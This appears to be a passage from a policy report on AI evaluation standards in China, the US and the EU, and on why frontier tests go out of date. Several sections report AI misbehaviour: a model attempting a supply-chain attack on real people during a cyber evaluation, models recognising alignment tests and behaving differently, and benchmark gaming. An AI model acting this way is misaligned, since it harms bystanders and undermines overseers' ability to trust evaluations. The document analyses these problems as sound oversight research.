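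In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied those details in TC260-003, a technical document with less formal status than a national standard. It directly supports the Interim Measures, because companies preparing to file use it for their assessments and submit the results.

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five categories: content contrary to "core socialist values" (such as inciting subversion), discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of specialised services such as medical information. The company writes its own questions and runs two kinds of test. In the first, it draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 and checks whether the model's answers are acceptable. In the second, it checks whether the model refuses the right questions, using one bank of questions it should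 refuse and another of questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and culture. The bank of questions it should answer prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive.

In April 2025, the committee turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which kept the main test figures and took effect that November.

| Feature | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 | Outcome |
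|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Technical document | Recommended national standard | Changed |
| Term for the data used in training | "Corpus" | "Training data" | Changed |
| Risks | 31 in five categories | 31 in five categories | Copied |
| Main question bank | At least 2,000 questions | At least 2,000 questions | Copied |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% | At least 90% | Copied |
| Refusal banks | At least 500 questions each | At least 500 questions each | Copied |
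| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 95% | At least 95% | Copied |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 5% | At most 5% | Copied |

The replacement kept the original document's contents, including all the main tests. It took about fourteen months, whereas the IASB took eighteen years to replace its interim insurance standard. The numbers also became more settled than the law they support, which was still called interim.

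A weakness in the 90 per cent mark can get carried along in this way. The mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can fail badly on one of them and still pass. TC260-003 requires at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two categories. With a bank of 2,000 questions, a model that gave unacceptable answers to all 50 questions on one risk, and to no others, would score about 97.5 per cent.

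Chance also affects the result. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89 per cent, just under the 90 per cent mark, would still reach that mark about one time in six on a random sample of 1,000 questions. A company that could keep repeating the test would eventually pass.

These faults may be tolerable in a test of everyday chatbot content, where an occasional bad answer is a nuisance the company can correct, but they would be serious in a test for help with biological weapons, where one reliable failure could matter more than a thousand harmless answers. Under TC260-003, companies should watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make such weapons, but the document sets no test for these longer-term dangers. The 31 risks that its question banks must cover concern the content of answers.

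None of this shows that the Chinese tests are locked in. The authorities wanted the tests to keep prohibited content out of public chatbots. To show lock-in, a critic would need evidence that the tests fail at this and that a better one is ready. The numbers may have survived because the committee thought they worked. It would be different if officials came to treat the same pass marks as proof that a frontier model was safe, which the tests were not designed to show.

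The case weakens the hopeful assumption that someone will rethink a stopgap's first tests when a formal standard arrives. A committee under pressure to finish has good reasons to reuse figures that companies already know how to meet.

### The American framework for access before release

The United States has since moved from a public compute threshold to classified benchmarks. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute threshold.

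The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would count as covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The public release may come later still. The order says that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

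Testing what a model can do avoids the problem Kaplan's figures show. A model that finds and exploits software flaws would count however little computation it had used. The order also directs the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, which implies they will keep it up to date, but it sets no schedule for updates and no end date for the framework.

The Congressional Research Service identified several possible gaps in July, before the framework was finished. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The service also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would have to consider that the government has other ways to stop a release.

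Officials met the deadline at the start of August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House then declined to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Some large companies have read it, but Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Stan also describes a coalition of left and right that wants the text published.

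The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project asked for the records on 7 August and later sued. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Its index lists a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified material, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government did so despite a September agreement with the group.

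Outsiders have lost another source of comparison. In June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

The public therefore knows that the benchmark tests cyber abilities and that the NSA sets the threshold. It doesn't know which tasks the benchmark includes, how hard the testers try to draw out a model's full abilities, what score makes a model "covered" or what happens when a model does alarmingly well. Outsiders also can't apply the three-part test. They can't show that a secret threshold misses dangerous models or that a different threshold would be better, and they may not find out whether the NSA has ever changed it.

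Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and hostile states would learn which weaknesses worry American officials most. China's rules avoid part of this problem by publishing the size of the question banks and the pass marks while leaving each company to write its own questions. A secret threshold is also hard for other governments to copy, so it can't spread from one law to the next as 10²⁶ did. These arguments support keeping the questions and perhaps the score secret, but the NSA could, without revealing either, state publicly once a year that it had re-examined the threshold and whether it had changed it.

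## How quickly frontier model evaluations go out of date

An evaluation of a frontier model is informative only if a more dangerous model would get a different result from a safer one. This applies to the NSA's secret benchmark, the Chinese question banks and the tests that developers run under the EU code. A test that meets this condition one year may not meet it the next, mainly because scores reach the ceiling, test material leaks into training, models recognise the test, or people start using models for work that the test never covered.

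### Scores at the ceiling

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It could not get one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR concluded that finding the limit by testing alone would require writing more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

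A perfect score on a test still gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If the hardest task in the test takes an engineer two days, a perfect score shows that the model can do two days' work, but a model that could do a month's work would get the same score.

Evaluators without hard enough tests depend more on evidence from the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 that September, it ran only a few tests of its own. Its main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic. METR doesn't say that a lack of hard enough tests was the reason, and it had only ten working days of access.

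Anthropic has had the same problem with its own tests. According to a report carried by the investment platform Webull, the company wrote in August 2026 that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer captured increases in ability. Anthropic was trying to determine whether AI had doubled the pace of its research, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as the point at which self-improving models might become a concern. It concluded that AI had not, but with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a company can miss when its tests are saturated.

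Scores on a test can rise a long way before the test reaches its ceiling. The Remote Labor Index tries AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index now separates the leading models better than it did at the start, when every agent failed nearly every project.

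A cut-off based on the index would have gone out of date much faster than the index itself. If a regulator had required extra safeguards in October 2025 for any agent that scored above 10 per cent, the rule would have covered no agents at first. A year later it would have covered all three of these models, including two well behind the leader.

### Test material in the training data

Public benchmarks circulate online, so their questions and answers can end up in training data. OpenAI confirmed in its GPT-4 technical report that the model's training had included data from two mathematics benchmarks, as Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bench-2-CoP*.

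Leaked test questions can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test have leaked, and the model gets all of those right but only 60 per cent of the rest. It scores 68 per cent, eight points higher than on the unleaked questions alone. Those extra points overstate the model's safety if the questions test whether it refuses harmful requests. If they test dangerous knowledge, the extra points overstate the danger, and the developer may take precautions it doesn't need.

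It is hard for outsiders to measure how far test questions have leaked into training data because the leading developers do not publish that data. Some researchers now assume that public questions may have leaked, so they change them. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, ran 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks on 18 models. They varied each item in four ways and also placed it in a simulated workplace scenario. They left results for the original wording out of the final scores because a model might have memorised the items. When they counted only a model's worst result on each item, its score fell by 14 to 37 points compared with the average.

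The worst of several results will always be at or below the average, and a human rater found that 17 per cent of a sample of the altered items no longer tested the same harm. Even so, these figures show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on how a question is worded, though they do not measure leakage. A good result on one fixed wording is therefore weak evidence about the others, even if nothing has leaked.

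A developer can also spoil a test by training the model on similar questions, even without copying any from the test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

### Models that recognise a test

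Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

When a model may suspect that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is much weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 cases and the model behaves well in all of them. If they trust every case equally, they can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such cases. If they trust only the 40 cases in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test, the limit rises to about 7 per cent. The true limit may be higher still, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning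 it.

But a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic tried to measure the influence on behaviour more directly for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through transcripts of its automated audits, and a judge model rated each one from 1 to 10. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or higher, meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. A regulator would need that estimate to correct the result.

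The evidence is stronger when a model behaves badly. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (slipping harmful code into software that others rely on) against real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

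Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. Rerunning the same evaluation won't settle this if the models recognise it each time.

Awareness of being tested may also become harder to detect. Evaluators often find it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model and found that many had weakened since May, some faster than they expected. If a model's reasoning becomes less revealing, it could show suspicion of a test in a smaller share of cases without being any less aware.

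### Work that the test never covered

Question sets test single replies, but people now give models long projects to carry out alone. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR says that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as the results are easy to check. They did much worse when a task needed stealth, strategic judgement or an understanding of an adversary. METR used eight open-ended challenges as well as benchmarks, and looked at how companies used agents internally. It put little weight on benchmarks of how models tend to behave.

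Prandi and colleagues measured how poorly public benchmarks covered this kind of danger. They identified the benchmarks that five leading developers reported in their documents, left out those that only tested coding or mathematics, and kept five common ones. They added a newer benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, which brought the total to 194,955 questions. They checked each question against the 13 abilities and 9 tendencies that the EU code lists as sources of systemic risk.

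There were too many questions to label by hand, so experts labelled 597 and the researchers compared three AI models' labels with theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts best, with an agreement of 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers used it to label the whole set and grouped the results under the EU code's four main risks.

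| Risk | Questions counted towards it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | 642 on persuading, manipulating or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on these weapons |
| Cyber attacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on attacking computer systems |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

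The 88 per cent figure for manipulation is misleading because Prandi and colleagues included questions on hallucination and social bias. They treated a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question as a hallucination. Only 642 questions, about 0.3 per cent of the total, dealt with manipulation itself. Similarly, 813 of the 844 questions on loss of control concerned conflict with human values, and most of those came from philosophy exams.

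Counting questions is a crude way to measure attention to a risk, because fifty well-designed questions about biological weapons could be worth more than a hundred thousand exam questions. The study also leaves out the specialised and often confidential tests that companies run themselves or commission from groups such as METR. It therefore shows that a company could not use the benchmarks it usually advertised to demonstrate compliance, but not that developers ignored these dangers.

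The newer work by Emmerson and colleagues suggests that the public material has improved, or was at least available to anyone who looked for it. Their 19 benchmarks cover all four risks, but they chose the benchmarks for that purpose. Prandi and colleagues mostly studied the benchmarks that developers liked to report, so the two studies do not measure the same thing. Emmerson and colleagues say that coverage is still uneven and that their scores do not fully measure systemic risk or legal compliance.

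### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

These problems all affect judgements about overall risk. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed whether the report justified the new rating.

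Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

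An assessment that relies on a model's limited abilities has to be renewed as models improve. It also needs tests that can show where those limits are, and in June METR's hardest software tasks had failed to do this for Mythos 5. METR also had evidence from earlier work that agents were weak at stealth and could not hide a large unauthorised operation from an active investigation. But it had warned at the time that such operations would become much more plausible in the coming months. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by the time the review came out.

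Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities and more awareness of tests than the company believes.

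### What dates fast and what lasts

Named benchmarks, score cut-offs and elicitation recipes go out of date faster than other parts of an evaluation. A benchmark can stay in use after it has stopped being informative. All five developers in Prandi and colleagues' review still reported results on MMLU, a set of exam questions that predates ChatGPT. Cut-offs can change within months. Anthropic's August report, published six months after the previous one, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

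Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, directly affects the model's score. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, compared eight companies' reporting on elicitation with the EU code's provisions. Five of the companies did not mention elicitation. In cyber tests, OpenAI gave its model 12 attempts at some tasks, and Google DeepMind gave its model between 10 and 50.

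The number of attempts alone can decide a result. A model that succeeds on 10 per cent of single attempts has about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts, and is almost certain to do so in 50. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the model would count as safe if allowed one attempt and dangerous if allowed 12. Time limits have a similar effect. Google DeepMind used runs of 45 minutes and two hours in its tests of AI research. Those limits may have been generous for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they could cut short an agent that can finish a project lasting weeks.

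Requirements for validity, reproducibility, independence and access should last much longer because they do not depend on any particular model. A valid test measures the danger it is meant to measure. The philosophy questions in MMLU are not a valid test of loss of control, whether models answer 40 or 99 per cent correctly, because knowing about ethics is different from acting ethically.

A test is reproducible if someone else can run it and get about the same result. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, examined published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5 per cent of them lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold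 about half the time. A rule requiring testers to publish their settings and number of attempts would have been useful five years ago and would still be useful for next year's tests.

An evaluator can have strong independence but weak access, or the reverse. METR had little access for its October review, but Anthropic removed nothing from the text, and its feedback led to only minor changes. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders could not check much of the reasoning. Evaluators will also need more access over time. A few days of querying a model may be enough for a question set, while investigating a company's own agents can require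 internal records and weeks on site.

### How long a test stays useful

The Remote Labor Index offers one way to estimate how long a test stays useful. Suppose the index stops being very informative once the best agent scores 90 per cent. If the top score keeps rising by the same number of points each month as it did in the index's first year, it will reach 90 per cent in early 2028. But scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top, and an S-shaped curve through the same two results reaches 90 per cent in late summer 2027. These estimates give the index a useful life of about 22 to 28 months.

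That is probably near the upper end for a test of abilities, because the index started with almost all its projects unsolved. A test on which the best model already scores 40 per cent would leave less room for improvement. Anthropic's task-based tests lost some of their value between two reports six months apart, although the company had presumably built some of them before the first report. A reasonable working estimate is therefore that a fixed test of a frontier model's abilities stays useful for between six months and a little over two years. The table also gives rough estimates for other parts of an evaluation.

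| Part of an evaluation | Rough useful life | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation recipe | 3 to 12 months | Anthropic introduced four Mythos models between April and November 2026 |
| Score cut-off | 6 to 12 months | Anthropic updated two thresholds in six months |
| Fixed test of abilities | 6 months to just over 2 years | Remote Labor Index; Anthropic's saturated tests |
| Fixed test of behaviour | Possibly over already for the newest models | UK AISI's 96 per cent; Anthropic's 43 per cent |
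| Requirements for validity, reproducibility, independence and access | Many years | They do not depend on a particular model |

These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on a handful of cases, mostly from one developer. People are also more likely to write about a test that models beat quickly than about one that still works, and two results are too few to determine the shape of a curve. The typical life of a capability test could easily be half or twice as long as the range suggests.

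How quickly evaluations go out of date also depends on how fast developers choose to advance their models. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that they had slowed part of their training to improve safety. If they and others slow down further, tests of ability will last longer. Tests of behaviour would benefit less, because current models already recognise many of them as tests.

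## Which evaluation requirements in the EU code are fixed and which can move

The EU code mostly avoids fixing the parts of an evaluation that go out of date fastest. It names no benchmark, sets no pass mark and prescribes no specific elicitation procedure. Companies must use state-of-the-art methods but can choose which ones. But the code also contains some lists, numbers and exemptions that only a new version of the code can change. One exemption uses models released before July 2025 as a reference point for safety.

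The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text and a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting. The table below covers the clauses that matter most for evaluation. Its risk ratings are judgements about how easily each clause could outlast its usefulness. The chapter is less than 17 months old, and nobody has yet shown that any part of it meets the three conditions for lock-in.

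| Clause | What it fixes | What lets it change | Lock-in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations (Measure 3.2) | State-of-the-art quality; some open-ended testing | Named methods are only examples | Low, if the AI Office enforces it |
| Rigour (Appendix 3.1) | Validity and reproducibility | Little needs to change | Low |
| Elicitation (Appendix 3.2) | Tests must match likely misusers and real use | The bar rises as their tools improve | Low |
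| Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | At least one every 12 months | The company must act sooner if it has grounds | Low |
| Model Report updates (Measure 7.6) | Every six months for the most capable models | Better test methods can trigger an earlier update | Low |
| Specified risks (Appendix 1.4) | Four risks that every company must assess | Companies must add others they identify | Medium |
| Risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | Capabilities as the basis | Companies choose the cut-offs | Medium |
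| Testing time (Appendix 3.4) | An example of at least 20 business days | "Appropriate" time may be longer or shorter | Medium |
| Evaluators' qualifications (Appendix 3.4) | A PhD, a published method or three years' work | The list is indicative | Low to medium |
| External evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Two exemptions | More evaluators may enter the market | Medium |
| Safe reference models (Appendix 2) | Models released before the chapter can qualify | A reference can lose its status | High |

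### What "at least state-of-the-art" requires

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", and Appendix 3 sets the same standard for elicitation. The chapter's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at the time. A company therefore can't meet Measure 3.2 just by showing that its rivals run the same test.

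Suppose eight developers all use test A to measure a model's ability to attack computer systems. Two of them and a government institute also use test B, which finds abilities that A misses, and other laboratories have reproduced its results. Test C, published last month, looks better still, but nobody has reproduced its results. Test A is best practice and test B is the state of the art. Test C is not ready, because Appendix 3 also requires results that are reproducible, accurate within the test and informative about behaviour outside it. If all eight developers switch to B, then B becomes best practice and they have to look for something better.

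The definition's literal wording causes a problem when nothing better than B exists, because B is then both the forefront and the common practice. The sensible reading is that B is enough, since nobody can use a method that does not exist. Under a recital in the chapter's preamble, a less advanced method is also acceptable if it can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, an old question set might be enough to show that a weak model cannot provide useful information about weapons.

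The elicitation clause adds two requirements that change with how models are used and misused. A company has to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as likely misusers could, and it has to test the model with the kinds of tools it will have in real use. The drafters therefore didn't have to predict how many attempts misusers would give a model. If criminals start giving it 50 attempts at each break-in, a company that allows it only one in testing no longer complies.

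Other clauses are less demanding and require only "appropriate" risk scenarios, monitoring after release and safety mitigations. Under the glossary, a company can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced, as long as the method suits its purpose. Common practice can therefore be enough for many of the ways a company uses its test results, but the tests themselves must meet a higher standard.

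### Who decides what the state of the art is

The chapter does not say who decides, but in practice the company decides first, when it chooses its tests. Under Measure 10.1 it must keep a record of why it relied on a particular best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method, and show this to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can disagree. The preamble says the chapter should be read in accordance with the Office's guidance, so the Office could announce, without changing the code, that a test had fallen behind.

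The Commission's AI Office also seeks outside advice. In the *Call for participants* (2026), the Commission invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on the state of the art in embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. The Office particularly wants to hear from people who have carried out such evaluations or published proposals for them, and it will also draw on developers' views. These people know the subject best, but they also benefit if their own approach becomes the accepted one.

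Even a standard that can change could settle on common practice if nobody defines it. A company can defend its test most easily by pointing out that everyone else uses it, and shared documents make companies' methods more alike. METR (2025) released a template framework for the code that anyone may copy, with sections on choosing evaluations and on similarly safe models. METR warns that the template may not reflect its view of an ideal framework, but a small company with few specialists would naturally start from it.

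In *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss observes that the final text cut back the detail on frameworks and suggests that the Commission may be hoping for a market-led consensus. But the code's glossary calls a consensus among providers "best practice". If the AI Office accepted such a consensus as proof of the state-of-the-art testing required by Measure 3.2, it would weaken that requirement without changing the text.

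Companies have little reason to prevent this on their own. As in the example of the ten developers, the first company to adopt a better test pays for it and may have to report more alarming results than its rivals. The state-of-the-art clause makes it a breach of the code to keep using a worse test, but this matters only if someone at the AI Office knows about the better one and is willing to insist on it.

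In 2025 the chairs doubted that the AI Office could do this. They praised its staff but wrote that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people. The Office has since made some progress. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to an advisory body in November 2026. Evaluation practice is most likely to settle where the Office has no expert who can compare companies' methods.

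### Open-ended tests, better alternatives and regular reviews

Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore a model to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of its abilities instead of working through a fixed list of tasks. Evaluators can keep making the work harder, which helps with the problem METR had when its hardest tasks could not reveal the limits of Mythos 5. But the chapter sets no minimum amount of testing, so even an afternoon of exploration could count unless the AI Office objects that it was not appropriate for the risk.

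A recital on innovation encourages alternatives to the usual methods. If a company demonstrates equal or better safety results by more efficient means, its method should count as an advance in the state of the art and merit "consideration for wider adoption". This covers a method that gives the same assurance for half the price, but not one that finds more dangers and costs twice as much. The company may still use the more expensive method, and Measure 3.2 may require it once it becomes the state of the art, but the recital gives no extra encouragement. American reactor operators had a similar choice after 1988, and the new calculation mainly attracted plants that could make money from it.

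Each company must assess its safety framework at least every 12 months after a model's release. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its adherence to it, has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident or a large change in a model's abilities. The assessment must cover how the company expects to develop and use its models over the following 12 months. The company must keep the framework at least state-of-the-art and record in a changelog what it changed and why.

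The Model Report is a separate document in which the company tells the AI Office how it tested a model and why it considers the risks acceptable. The company has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds, and the code lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as one example. A company that tested a model in January could therefore have to reconsider its conclusion in April because of a new test, even if the model had not changed.

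For its most capable models, the company must also update the report every six months. It can skip this update if the model has not changed, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month. When a better test appears for an unchanged model, the company therefore has to update the report only if it judges that the new test seriously weakens its earlier case.

These intervals suit frontier tests, which go out of date quickly. A score cut-off may last only 6 to 12 months, so a yearly review could come late, but a six-monthly report gives the AI Office a fairly early chance to notice that a cut-off is outdated. The reviews require companies to reconsider their own methods, but not the clauses of the code. The code's four specified risks and its exemptions could stay as they were in 2025 even if a company completed every review on time for ten years.

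### The parts that only a new text can change

Every company must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights and considering information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. Assessments can therefore cover new dangers without a revision of the code. But the four named risks will probably get most of the money and expertise, because a company can't argue that they don't apply to it.

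For each of these four risks, a company has to define tiers of increasing danger by what a model can do. For biological weapons, the first tier might cover models that give an amateur modest help with a known pathogen, and the second might cover models that help an expert design a new one. The company chooses the tiers and cut-offs, which must be measurable. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so if the model reaches the top tier, the company has to add another above it. The company can therefore update the cut-offs as models improve, but it must still define the tiers by capability.

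Capabilities are a sensible basis for risk tiers on biological weapons, where the main question is how much help a model could give. They work less well for loss of control, because two models may be equally able to evade human oversight when only one tends to try. The code allows companies to include such tendencies in their tiers but does not require it.

Appendix 3 gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most evaluations, including designing or adapting a test, fixing faults, running it and analysing the results. The figure is not binding, but it is the only number given and is easy to quote, as 0.80 was in American hiring law. Four working weeks may be generous for a question set. If an agent needs two weeks for a single task, evaluators can run many copies in parallel, but they will have little time left to repair a faulty task and rerun it.

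The qualifications for evaluation teams are also flexible. There are three indications of expertise: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; and three years' work in a relevant field, or the equivalent in a new one. Recognising the designers of widely used tests slightly favours people with a stake in existing methods. The AI Office is separately working on a scoring system for outside evaluators, and in its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) it describes its views as open to change as the field develops.

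Companies must test a model themselves and also have independent external evaluators test it. They are exempt from the external testing if the model is similarly safe to a reference model, or if they look for qualified evaluators early enough and fail to appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as its example of a sufficient search. A company that uses this second exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

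This second exemption made sense in 2025, when few organisations could test for these dangers. It should matter less as more evaluators enter the market, but it has no end date. It could also reduce demand for evaluators, because a company that fails to find one can still release its model.

### How a safe reference model works

A safe reference model is one that a company may treat as acceptably safe and use as a yardstick for later models. The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model may be a reference for biological weapons but not for cyber attacks. A model can be a reference if it meets three conditions:

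1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or the company has put it through the full risk assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report.
2. The company knows enough about how the model works and what it can do. The chapter assumes this for the company's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

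The drafters needed a starting point, because no model had been through the new process when the chapter came out. But under the first condition, a model can qualify by its release date without being assessed. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time, so all three meet the condition. Companies have until August 2027 to make models of that age comply with the AI Act. Until then, a company could use one as a point of comparison without having to show that the model itself complies.

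A newer reference model has been through the full assessment, but the company carried out that assessment itself. The AI Office must have received the Model Report but does not have to approve it.

A later model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions of its own:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities related to the risk, within a negligible margin of error.
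3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk is greater.

Suppose a company released a large model in May 2025 and wants to release a cheaper one in January 2027. On three invented benchmarks, the old model scored 72 for general reasoning, 65 for biology and 41 for planning laboratory work. The new one scores 70, 65 and 38. The company foresees no new kind of misuse and knows of no other relevant difference, so it treats the new model as similarly safe for biological risk. It reaches the same conclusion for every other risk it has identified.

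| Duty | Ordinary new model | Similarly safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risks | Yes | Yes |
| Run internal evaluations | Yes | Yes |
| Have outsiders evaluate the model | Yes, unless the search for evaluators fails | No |
| Give outsiders free access after release | Yes | No |
| Send the AI Office a Model Report | Yes | Yes, with reasons for the comparison |
| Update the report every six months | For the company's most capable models | No, if similarly safe for every identified risk |
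| Publish a summary of the report | If needed to assess or reduce the risk | No |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes |

The company still has to do most of its own work, and the AI Office still sees the report, but outside evaluators and the public lose access to most information about the model. If the new model had scored higher than the old one on cyber attacks, the company would have needed outside evaluators for that risk only, but it would have lost the exemption from six-monthly updates.

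The rule is reasonable when the comparison is sound, because repeating a month of outside testing on a weaker version of a familiar model would waste scarce experts' time. It can't exempt a new frontier model by comparison with one from 2025, since the new model would score much higher. It will mainly be used for smaller and cheaper models, which limits the damage it can do.

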